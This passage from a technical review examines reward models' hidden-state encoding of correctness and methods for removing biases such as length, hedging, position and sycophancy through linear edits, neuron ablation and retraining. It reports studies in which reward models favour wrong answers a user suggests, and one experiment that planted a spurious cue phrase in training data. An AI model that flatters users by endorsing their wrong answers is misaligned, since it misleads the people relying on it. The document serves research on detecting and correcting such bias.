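Luo and colleagues (2025) instead derive decomposed reward models from principal components. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The components are uncorrelated, which removes the problem of collinearity, but they need not match attributes that a person would name. In the example with length and detail, the first component is the sum of the two and the second is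 their difference. The score depends only on detail, but 90% of its variance comes through the first component, which weights length and detail equally. An analyst who labeled that component "length" would wrongly conclude that the reward model mostly rewards long responses.

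## Correctness that a reward model encodes but does not reward

Decomposing a reward model's score can't reveal information that is in the network but doesn't affect the score. The most valuable information of this kind would be whether an answer is correct. If the model's activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones even when the wrong one scored higher, a developer could repair the score without collecting new preference labels.

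Take a prompt x with a correct response y⁺ and a wrong response y⁻. The score misranks this pair if r(x, y⁻) > r(x, y⁺). A probe with direction c identifies the correct response if

c · h(x, y⁺) > c · h(x, y⁻)

where h is an activation from the same reward model. The hypothesis is that a probe fitted on other pairs identifies the correct response in well over half of the misranked ones.

A probe's accuracy on all pairs can't show whether a reward model encodes correctness that it doesn't reward. Suppose the model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and a correctness probe also gets 80 right. If the probe has just learned w again, it fails on the same 20 pairs as the score. If its errors are unrelated to the score's, it gets about 16 of those 20 right.

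High accuracy on misranked pairs doesn't prove that a probe detects correctness either, because the probe can score well by favoring whatever the reward model is biased against. For example, AllenAI's model often scores a short wrong solution above a long correct one. In those pairs, a probe that measures only length would pick the correct solution every time.

### How the head can leave correctness out

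Suppose the final activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the response agrees with the user's suggested answer, and the second is 1 if the response is correct. Let w = (2, 0.2) and b = 0, and let the probe read the second entry.

| User's suggestion | Response | Activation | Score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | correct | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 1 |
| None | wrong | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The wrong answer | correct | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 1 |
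| The wrong answer | wrong | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |

Without a suggestion, the correct response scores 0.2 higher than the wrong one. With a suggestion, the wrong response scores 1.8 higher, although the probe still separates the two perfectly. The correctness direction has a cosine of only 0.10 with w, close to the value of 0 at which correctness would not affect the score.

The training objective is a reason to doubt that this happens often at the final layer. Bradley-Terry training shifts w toward any direction that helps separate chosen from rejected responses, so a correctness direction that predicted the labels should gain weight. The direction could stay nearly orthogonal to w if raters often chose wrong answers, or if correctness rarely determined which response they chose. Correctness could also be readable from an earlier layer or token without reaching the activation that the head uses.

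*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* fine-tuned Skywork-Llama-8B on 1,000 pairs in which the chosen response gave harmful medical or financial advice. On 799 new pairs, the original model always scored the sound advice higher, while the fine-tuned versions preferred the harmful advice in 88% to 98% of cases. At the last token, the average angle between the activations for sound and harmful advice fell from 27.6 degrees to about 3.5. The angle between activations averaged over the whole response fell only from 28.8 degrees to 22.5, so most of the difference remained at positions that the reward head doesn't read. A small angle doesn't mean that the information is gone, because a control model trained to prefer politeness ended with an angle of about 4 degrees and still ranked the sound advice higher in 90% of pairs.

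### Wrong answers that win once the user suggests them

The best behavioral evidence comes from a test of sycophancy by Fein and colleagues. For each reward model, they kept only the multiple-choice questions on which it scored the correct option highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message, sometimes correct and sometimes wrong, and measured how often the model favored it. On these questions, an ideal model would favor every correct suggestion and no wrong ones.

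| Reward model | Agrees with wrong suggestion | Agrees with correct suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 |

The difference between how often a model agrees with correct suggestions and how often it agrees with wrong ones roughly measures how much correctness still matters after a suggestion. A model that responded only to the suggestion would agree equally often with both, as DeBERTa nearly does. The four newer models agree far more often with correct suggestions, so correctness still affects their scores, though agreement sometimes outweighs it. This fits a small positive weight on correctness better than a weight of zero.

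DeBERTa stopped favoring the correct answer in about 40% of cases where the user had suggested it, and Skywork-Llama-8B did so in 11%. Sycophancy can't explain these changes, so adding any text to the prompt may disturb the ranking. Adding a neutral sentence of similar length instead would show how often that happens.

Lucky guesses also pass the filter. If a model can identify the right answer to 40% of four-option questions and ranks the options at random on the rest, it gets 55% right, and more than a quarter of those correct answers are lucky guesses. Repeating each question with reworded or reordered options would remove most of these guesses.

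These results show that a suggestion can lead the model to prefer a wrong answer even where it otherwise reliably picks the right one, but they don't show how. The last activation may still encode which answer is correct, with agreement outweighing correctness in the score. The network may instead compute correctness in a middle layer and lose it before the head. Or the suggestion may change the computation, for instance because the network treats the user's statement as evidence, so that the activations represent the wrong answer as correct. The scores would look the same in each case. Fein and colleagues could not use a linear edit to remove agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems, which suggests that the two kinds of agreement are entangled.

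### What correctness probes have found

Most probe evidence comes from language models that write answers, not from reward models that score them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt competition problems from the MATH dataset. They averaged the activations over each solution, compressed the average to 50 numbers, and fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was correct. In cross-validation on 3,000 examples, the classifier was about 80% accurate at every layer.

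The model solved about 47% of MATH problems in one attempt, so always predicting failure would be right about 53% of the time. The probe is clearly more accurate than that. But it is similarly accurate on early layers, which have done little more than process individual words. This suggests that part of the signal is simple, such as vocabulary that reveals how hard the problem is.

Guo and colleagues then trained a small linear scorer on the activations from all layers and tokens. Given 64 solutions to each MATH problem, it picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 53.4% for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model. The scorer had the advantage of training on 48,000 labeled solutions to problems from the same dataset, but a reward model fine-tuned on similar data reached only 50.2%. The activations of the model that wrote the solutions therefore contain useful information that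 the reward models' scores don't capture. These results don't establish whether the reward models' own activations also contain it.

Almost no studies directly test whether reward models encode correctness that they don't reward. The closest is *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which froze a range of reward models and fitted linear classifiers to the last token's final activation. One task was to predict whether people had rated a response from HelpSteer as correct. Accuracy ranged from 64.7% to 74.5% for the reward models in the main comparison and from 58.8% to 69.4% for five baselines built on ordinary language models. Huo and colleagues describe the baselines as also trained on preference data, so the difference doesn't isolate what preference training adds.

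These accuracies may also be no better than a constant guess. Probes on two quite different reward models both scored exactly 74.5%, the highest figure in the comparison, then fell to about 28% when the task had three classes instead of two. This could happen if both probes gave every response the same label, in which case 74.5% is the share of the larger class. The task also uses single responses, so it doesn't show how the probes would do on misranked pairs.

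Nobody seems to have published that test. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) fits probes to a reward model's activations to detect sycophancy, not correctness. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) uses reward-model activations to improve policy training, on the premise that a single score compresses much richer information. That premise is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that the score loses information about correctness.

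### Ruling out other explanations for a successful probe

The most common alternative explanation is that the probe detects something visible in the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe selected one of four sampled answers to each of 39 questions. Its selection was correct 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only the answer's length and a few facts about its format was correct 35 times.

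Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, set a stricter standard before running their test. A probe had to beat the best baseline that did not use activations by at least 0.05 in AUC. Their correctness probe reached 0.81 on reasoning models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was statistically significant but smaller than the required 0.05.

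Their results also show that average performance can hide failures on difficult cases. Among failed solutions that could still have succeeded until a single step ruined them, the larger model's probe rated 81% as probably correct. These plausible mistakes are probably also the ones that reward models misrank.

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* gives an example of a misleading result. The researchers took solutions from reinforcement learning runs and labeled 1,000 with high rewards as good reasoning and 1,000 with low rewards as bad. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts and kept the features that best separated the two groups. On a scale from 0 (the groups overlap) to 1 (complete separation), the selected features scored 0.79, while the full set of features scored 0.005.

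Much of that jump came from selecting the features and measuring the separation on the same texts. The groups also differed in completeness. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, and the median length was 1,211 words for the good solutions and 453 for the bad. A classifier that used only the words reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. One that used only length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was properly closed reached 0.70 in cross-validation, though with a wide margin of error. The activations may still encode the quality of the reasoning, but this comparison can't show it. A fair test would compare correct and wrong solutions that are all complete and similar in length.

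The choice of fitting data can also make a probe fail even when the information is present. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted only on prompts where a language model was supposed to answer truthfully. In that data, the true answer was always the answer the task required, so a probe could track either one. On prompts that required false answers, these probes had an AUC near zero, while probes fitted on both kinds of prompt reached 1.0. The same problem could arise with a reward model if the probe were fitted only on pairs that the score ranks correctly. The probe could then learn to track the score instead of correctness, and it would fail on every misranked pair.

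A *control task* checks whether a probe is powerful enough to memorize its data. The analyst gives each question a random label, fits the same kind of probe, and tests it on new answers to the same questions. If it does nearly as well as the correctness probe, it is probably recognizing questions. Memorization is a real danger because a linear probe on 4,096 entries can usually fit any labeling of a few thousand examples. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes policies, includes such a check and also adjusts accuracy for the most common class:

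recovery = (accuracy − majority share) / (1 − majority share)

For Guo and colleagues' probe, this gives about (0.80 − 0.53) / 0.47, or 57% of the possible improvement over a constant guess.

Fitting the same probe to the original language model can show where the reward model's information about correctness came from. Equal accuracy on the two models would suggest that the reward model inherited this information from pretraining, while higher accuracy on the reward model would suggest that preference training made correctness easier to decode. In either case, the reward model could still encode correctness without rewarding it.

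Testing a reward head on a different domain can reveal that it relies on cues found only in its fitting data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward head for image captions that had learned to distinguish human-written captions from model-written ones. On a benchmark where models wrote both responses, the same head tended to favor the wrong one.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

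Even a sound probe may not help correct errors. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's written responses flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards.

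They then tried to correct the 79 misses by editing the activations. Adding a direction that distinguished detected hazards from missed ones, at the highest strength, fixed 19 misses (24%) and caused 4 new ones. At a lower strength, it fixed 5 and caused 5 new ones. Increasing the 20 SAE features most associated with hazards changed nothing. In a second model, built to expose medical concepts that an analyst can adjust, editing the relevant concepts worked no better than editing random ones.

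The gap between what the activations encode and what the model writes is probably smaller than it appears. Basu and colleagues calculate a gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting the share of hazards detected from an AUC, which measures something else. They also counted detections with a keyword search, and an improved search raised the share from 45% to 73%. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe that recognized only the source of each case would reach an AUC of about 0.83.

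Their failures may not carry over to reward models, where an analyst doesn't have to steer the writing of a whole response. Adding λ times the probe's output to the score gives

w · h + b + λ(c · h) = (w + λc) · h + b

which is an ordinary reward model with a slightly different head. This works only if the probe reads the final activation, but an analyst can also add the output of a probe on an earlier layer as a separate term.

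Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, showed that probes can serve as a reward. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT to predict whether a correction or retraction had fixed a false claim, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then used the probes to train a policy to correct itself. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Ten points of that reduction came from the policy making fewer errors initially, and the rest came from correcting claims as it wrote and from the effect of those corrections on later text. Rewarding a correction with the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as using Gemini.

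### A decisive experiment

The test needs a reward model and questions with checkable answers. For each question, the analyst collects a correct and a wrong solution from the same language model, both complete and matched for length and format. The reward model scores each pair with no suggestion from the user, then with the user suggesting the correct answer, and then with the user suggesting the wrong one. The analyst keeps the questions for which the reward model reliably ranks the pair correctly without a suggestion. At the rate Fein and colleagues found for Skywork-Llama-8B, 1,000 such questions would produce about 300 misranked pairs when the user suggests the wrong answer. With 300 pairs, the margin of error for a probe that performs at chance is about 6 percentage points.

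The fitting data should include correct and wrong suggestions equally often, so that agreement with the user doesn't predict correctness and the probe can't learn to treat disagreement as a sign of it. The analyst then tests the probe on misranked pairs from a different subject, at every layer, using both the last token's activation and the average activation over the response. The analyst compares the results with those from a text-only classifier, a control task and the original language model.

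| Result on misranked pairs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probe picks the correct solution at the final layer's last token | The head gives correctness too little weight |
| It does so only in earlier layers or at other tokens | The network loses the information before the head |
| It favors the suggested wrong solution everywhere | The suggestion changes what the network encodes as correct |
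| It performs at chance everywhere | The activations don't encode correctness linearly on these pairs |

If a probe can read correctness from the final layer, a further test is needed to show that the reward head could use that information. The analyst would replace the head's weights w with w + λc, where c is the probe's direction, choose λ on separate data, and compare the result with adding a random direction of the same length. If adding c corrected many of the misranked pairs without misranking others, and adding the random direction did not, the reward model would have encoded correctness that its original score failed to reward.

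## Removing a linear direction from the score

Fein and colleagues try to remove the biases they measured by subtracting a linear direction, which can make a spurious attribute count for less in the score. Adding a correctness direction to the reward head could also make correctness count for more.

### Subtracting a direction from the activation

The method starts from the unwanted attribute's direction p, which is the difference of means between contrasting texts, such as verbose and concise solutions to the same math problem, scaled to length one. For every new response, the analyst then subtracts a multiple of the activation's component along p before the head reads it:

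h′ = h − a(p · h)p

Setting the strength a to 1 removes a direction fully. To remove several biases at once, Fein and colleagues first make the directions perpendicular to each other, so they don't subtract any overlap twice.

Because the head is linear, the new score is

w · h′ + b = w · h − a(w · p)(p · h) + b

and collecting the terms that multiply h gives

w′ = w − a(p · w)p

Subtracting the direction p from every activation h has the same effect on the score as editing the head's weights w once. At strength a, the score changes by −a(w · p)(p · h), so the edit does nothing if w is at right angles to p, even if the network clearly encodes the attribute. After the edit, the head's weight along p is (1 − a)(w · p). This is zero at full strength (a = 1), and above that it changes sign, so the model penalizes what it used to reward.

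Suppose the activation has two entries. The first is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and the second is the response's length in hundreds of words above some minimum. With w = (2, 1) and b = 0, a wrong response 300 words above the minimum scores 3, while a correct response at the minimum length scores 2. If the contrasting texts differ only in length, then p = (0, 1), p · w = 1 and w′ = (2, 0), so the edited score depends only on correctness.

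Now suppose the long texts were 100 words longer than the short ones and also correct 75 percentage points more often. The difference of means is (0.75, 1), which scales to p = (0.6, 0.8). Then p · w = 2 and w′ = (0.8, −0.6).

| Response | Activation | Original score | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Correct, long | (1, 3) | 5 | 2 | −1.0 |
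| Wrong, short | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, long | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | −1.8 |

Removing the tilted direction cuts the weight on correctness by more than half and turns the reward for length into a penalty, so a short wrong response now outscores a long correct one. Any good attribute that lies along p is removed from the score together with the bias. Carefully chosen contrasting texts can keep correctness out of p, but they can't separate a good attribute from a bad one if the network represents both along the same direction.

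### Effects on length, hedging and position

The next table shows results for two biases, both measured in percentage points. The length gap is the change in accuracy when the correct math solution is verbose instead of concise. The hedging penalty is the accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged.

| Reward model | Length gap, before | Length gap, after | Hedging penalty, before | Hedging penalty, after |
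|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The same procedure corrected a preference for long solutions in DeBERTa and a preference for short ones in most of the newer models, because the sign of w · p differs between them. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Removing the length preference reduced DeBERTa's accuracy to about 46%, whether the correct solution was concise or verbose, and the remaining score could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

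The hedging results are more encouraging than the penalties alone. Before the edit, most of the models preferred direct answers whether or not they could answer the question themselves. Afterwards, on questions they got right, all five models still preferred the direct version of the correct answer on every dataset, in 56% to 77% of cases. On questions they got wrong, they preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The models apparently had some information about their own reliability that a blanket penalty for hedging had obscured.

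Position was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues built a direction for answers at each position. Removing these directions reduced the spread of DeBERTa's math accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's spread only fell from 17.2 to 16.0. Skywork's activations did contain the position, since a linear classifier could read it from them quite well. The removal may have had little effect because the order of the options affects how well the network recognizes the correct one, which no edit to the head can undo.

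### Calibration and the strength of the edit

Fein and colleagues also repeated their calibration test after removing the directions for the three confidence labels at several strengths. The table shows the correlation between the label a model favors and its correctness:

| Reward model | No edit | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
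| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half in the AllenAI model and Skywork-Llama-8B, which started out better calibrated. In those two, the directions carried useful information about whether the answer was right as well as a bias toward confident labels. Half-strength removal preserved that information and raised the correlation in the AllenAI model. A developer can't tell in advance which strength is best for a new model, so they need questions with known answers to choose one for this use of the method.

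### What happens to general accuracy

Fein and colleagues ran the edited models on RewardBench 2 to check whether the edits had harmed accuracy. Average accuracy over the five models was 70.1% before any edit. They report 69.3% after removing either length or position alone, 70.1% after removing hedging, and 69.3% after removing all three, though averaging their results for individual models gives slightly different figures. They describe every edit as non-inferior to the original within a margin of 5 percentage points.

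A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out a loss as large as a chosen margin, whereas an ordinary significance test checks for evidence of any difference. An edit that reliably lowers the score by 2 points therefore passes easily when the margin is 5. Fein and colleagues set the margin to match the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so an edit could erase almost all of the top model's lead over the fifth-placed model and still pass.

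The measured accuracy losses are more reassuring than the test. DeBERTa lost the most, 2.2 points, but it started at 26.4% on a benchmark where guessing gives 25%, so it had little accuracy to lose. Among the useful models, the AllenAI model lost the most when removing the length direction lowered its accuracy from 79.8% to 77.9%, or about 9% more errors. For the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, no edit lowered accuracy by more than half a point.

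Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2, while none of the three Skywork models lost more than 0.1 points of accuracy. Fein and colleagues think the gap narrowed because the edit removed spurious differences, but it would also narrow if the direction carried real information about quality that other directions duplicate. The change matters in reinforcement learning because shrinking the gaps to a quarter of their size has much the same effect as quadrupling the KL penalty, unless the developer rescales the scores.

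The edits did carry over to texts unlike the ones used to build them. On RewardBench 2, removing the math-based length direction reduced the correlation between length and DeBERTa's score from 0.611 to 0.067. In the four newer models the correlation rose, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 in the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues expected a rise, since the edit removes a penalty for verbose text, but judged by this correlation alone, the edit would seem to have worsened length bias. The hedging edit reversed the preferred response in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain, at 3.29 out of 10 against 2.40. This confirms that the edit changes the intended attribute, but doesn't show that the new choices are better.

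### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Fein and colleagues also tested the length edit in best-of-N sampling, using the same 64 responses per AlpacaEval prompt on which they had measured length bias. For this test they built a new direction, rather than reusing the one from the math problems, by contrasting the two longest of 64 responses with the two shortest on 293 other AlpacaEval prompts. These responses are ordinary samples and may differ in far more than length, so the new direction has a greater risk of containing something useful.

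The average size of the correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In a length-adjusted comparison, a judge preferred the edited model's selections to the original's slightly more often than not for four of the five reward models, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. For the AllenAI model, the win rate was 46.2%, significantly worse than no edit. This model slightly favored short responses on these prompts, and removing that preference evidently removed something valuable as well.

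On math problems, where correctness is easy to check, the within-question correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the average accuracy of the selected solution rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole increase came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. This is unsurprising, since their scores already had almost no correlation with length on these solutions.

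Fein and colleagues also tested an earlier correction that estimates how scores vary with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. On the AlpacaEval responses, it reduced the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average correlation within prompts was 0.116, slightly higher than before. A correction can thus remove the correlation that researchers usually report without affecting the choices that a developer makes with the scores.

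### Agreement with the user

The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues built a direction from responses that agree with the user's suggested answer and responses that give a different one, then removed that direction. The table gives simple averages over their four datasets. The figures for wrong suggestions cover questions the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, and the figures for right suggestions cover questions it got wrong without one.

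| Reward model | Follows wrong suggestion, before | After | Follows right suggestion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

In every model, helpful agreement fell more than harmful agreement. In the AllenAI model, most of the agreement with correct user answers disappeared, while agreement with wrong ones stayed about the same. On math, its rate of agreement with wrong answers rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

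Part of this loss was unavoidable. When the reward model can't answer a question, it can't distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, so any edit that stops it from deferring to the user will also stop it from benefiting when the user is right. After the edit, the models accepted right suggestions close to 25% of the time, the rate expected from choosing randomly among four options. A fairer test would use only questions the model can answer and check whether it still favors the correct answer when the user suggests it.

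But this doesn't explain why so much harmful agreement survived. If one direction had accounted for all the effect of agreement, removing it fully should have brought the rate close to zero on questions the model can answer. A wrong suggestion probably also affects the score in other ways, for example by changing how the network evaluates each answer before the final layer.

### A property of the bias or of the tool?

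Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position "low-complexity" biases because linear removal corrects them, and call sycophancy and sensitivity to a language model's style "high-complexity" because it doesn't. They describe this division as empirical and don't claim that the network represents the two classes differently. To look for evidence of such a difference, they train a linear classifier to separate two groups of activations, remove the direction it used, and train another.

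| Bias | AUC of first classifier | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Position | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |

The ranges across the five reward models don't separate the two classes cleanly. Style looks much like position, with moderate separation that mostly disappears after removing one direction. Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction can't eliminate the style bias, but they don't report trying it.

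The sycophancy classifier had to separate agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one, while the edit removed the direction between agreement and disagreement. The low AUC therefore shows that the two kinds of agreement look similar at the final layer, but agreement itself could still lie along a single direction.

Whether removal counts as a success also depends on how the reward model should treat the attribute. Length shouldn't affect the score, and setting its weight to zero achieves that. Agreement should raise the score when the user is right and lower it when the user is wrong. Removing a direction can't produce this conditional preference, even if the network encodes agreement perfectly linearly. The division between biases that removal fixes and those it doesn't therefore reflects the method and the desired behavior at least as much as the biases themselves.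 It also varies by model, since linear removal nearly eliminated the position bias on math in DeBERTa but hardly changed it in Skywork-Llama-8B.

### Selecting edits for each dataset

BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, applies the same edit to the head but chooses the direction and strength differently. Its attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. An encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder, trained with measurements of the text and controlled rewrites, assigns a number z to each attribute. The direction C is the covariance between z and the activation over about 54,000 ordinary preference pairs, called the source data, and the edited head is

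w′ = w − λ [(w · C) / (C · C)] C

If p is C scaled to length one, this is the earlier formula with λ in place of a. At λ = 1, the edited score has no linear correlation with z on the source data.

The two kinds of direction are closely related. If z were 1 for responses with the attribute and 0 for the rest, C would be a multiple of the difference between the two groups' average activations. The important difference is that C comes from natural responses, so it includes whatever tends to accompany the attribute. This may explain why C had a much stronger effect than the encoder's own direction for the attribute, which raised accuracy by only about half a point on each test.

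To set the strength, Liu and colleagues tried twelve values of λ from 0.125 to 2 and kept the one that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on separate source pairs by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the original score varies with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. This requires responses from the new dataset but no preference labels, and 100 examples usually gave the same choice as the full set. One version applies the top-ranked edit, and another combines up to four. The table shows average accuracy over five reward models. The fine-tuning column shows results for the stronger of two methods that train the model further.

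| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuning | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

These are large gains for an edit to a single vector, but the benchmarks can't distinguish removing a bias from reversing it. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people chose the shorter response, so a model that always preferred shorter text would score 100%. For Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing the length direction at λ = 1 raised accuracy by 4.0 points. BiasReducer selected a higher strength, which penalizes length. That raised accuracy by 16.4 points, so most of the gain came from reversing the bias.

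Liu and colleagues report no general benchmark, so the main safeguard is the 2-point limit on the source pairs, which did restrict the edits. For one 8-billion-parameter model, λ = 1 would have raised accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard by 22.8 points, but the procedure selected a weaker edit that raised it by 9.2, evidently because the stronger edit reduced accuracy too much on ordinary pairs.

The edited scores also changed the responses of policies trained on them. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged their responses to 100 new prompts. The edited version reduced the share of unnecessarily verbose responses from 74% to 58% for one policy and from 70% to 55% for the other. Sycophantic responses fell from 8% to 4% and from 11% to 3%, but these differences amount to only a few responses. Quality ratings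 rose slightly for one policy and stayed the same for the other.

### Retraining with an identifiability guarantee

Editing the head can't remove information that the network has mixed into other directions. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues instead train a new reward model on a representation designed to exclude the spurious attribute (*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, 2025). They assume that hidden variables generate each text, and call a variable bias-free if it is statistically independent of a measured proxy for the attribute, such as word count. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the texts from two groups of variables, with a penalty that keeps one group independent of the proxy. A small network then learns to score responses from that group alone.

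Their main theorem gives conditions under which the learned group contains all of the information in the true bias-free variables and nothing else. It assumes that:

- the text is an invertible function of the hidden variables, so no two settings of them produce the same text
- the stand-in has a rich enough influence, meaning that the probability of any event that depends on the spurious variables differs between at least two of its values
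- the learned model matches the joint distribution of texts and stand-in exactly, which in practice would require unlimited data and successful training.

This avoids the assumption that a bias lies along one direction, but it doesn't protect good attributes that vary with the bias. If longer answers tend to be more complete, completeness isn't independent of length, so it counts as spurious under the definition and the method tries to discard it. In the small example, removing the tilted direction also removed correctness for a similar reason.

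A second theorem uses several raters instead of a stand-in. It assumes that each rater's judgement is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, and it recovers the variables that all the raters use. These are the bias-free variables only if every rater uses all the bias-free variables and no spurious variable influences every rater. If all the raters favored long answers, for example, length would count as part of what people really want.

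Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a known stand-in, using small models built from BERT and biases they planted themselves. In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to training responses so that the phrase usually accompanied the correct answer, then varied how often it did so in the test data. In the worst case, their model was 63% accurate, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model on the same BERT embeddings and 49% for random scores. In another, where product reviews that mentioned color were positive and those that mentioned size were negative, the worst-case accuracies were 60% for their model, 31% for the ordinary one and 49% for random scores. The method clearly reduced reliance on the planted cue, but the resulting models were only moderately better than chance. Nobody seems to have compared it with removing a direction from the head of a modern reward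 model.

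## Switching off neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Editing the head can't repair an error that the network makes before the final activation. An analyst can instead edit individual neurons or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in earlier layers and let the remaining layers process the result.

When an analyst switches off a neuron or feature, later layers may amplify the change, cancel it or spread it to unrelated judgements, so the analyst has to measure its effect on the score. Three studies published between March and May 2026 did this, one with neurons and two with sparse autoencoder features.

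### Holding style neurons at their medians

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used five attributes that a program can measure: the numbers of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the prompt. They ran each reward model on 500 pairs from RewardBench and calculated the rank correlation between each attribute and every neuron's activation at the last token. For each attribute, they selected the k neurons with the most positive correlations and the k with the most negative.

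Their method, CIRM, fixes these neurons at their median values over the 500 pairs, whatever response the model is scoring. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for short responses and 5 for long ones, with a median of 3. After the edit it outputs 3 for both, so it can't contribute to the gap between their scores. The new gap is

r(x, y₁ with m = m*) − r(x, y₂ with m = m*)

where m stands for the selected neurons' activations and m* for their medians. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect, the effect of switching responses while a mediator stays fixed. Setting the neurons to zero would also remove the difference, but the medians gave better results on benchmarks.

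The neurons are still selected by correlation, even though the formula is causal. A neuron that correlates with length may also carry information about completeness, which the edit would remove too. Correlation can also pick units that track the attribute poorly. When Liu and colleagues selected the feature of an ordinary SAE that best matched each attribute, the average correlation on new data was only 0.26, compared with 0.55 for features trained with measurements of the attributes.

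Shinoda and colleagues allowed seven values of k for each attribute, from 50 to 5,000, and tried 100 of the 16,807 possible combinations. They tested two reward models. The search selected about 21,500 neurons (1.7%) in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma 2, but only 1,900 (0.085%) in FsfairX.

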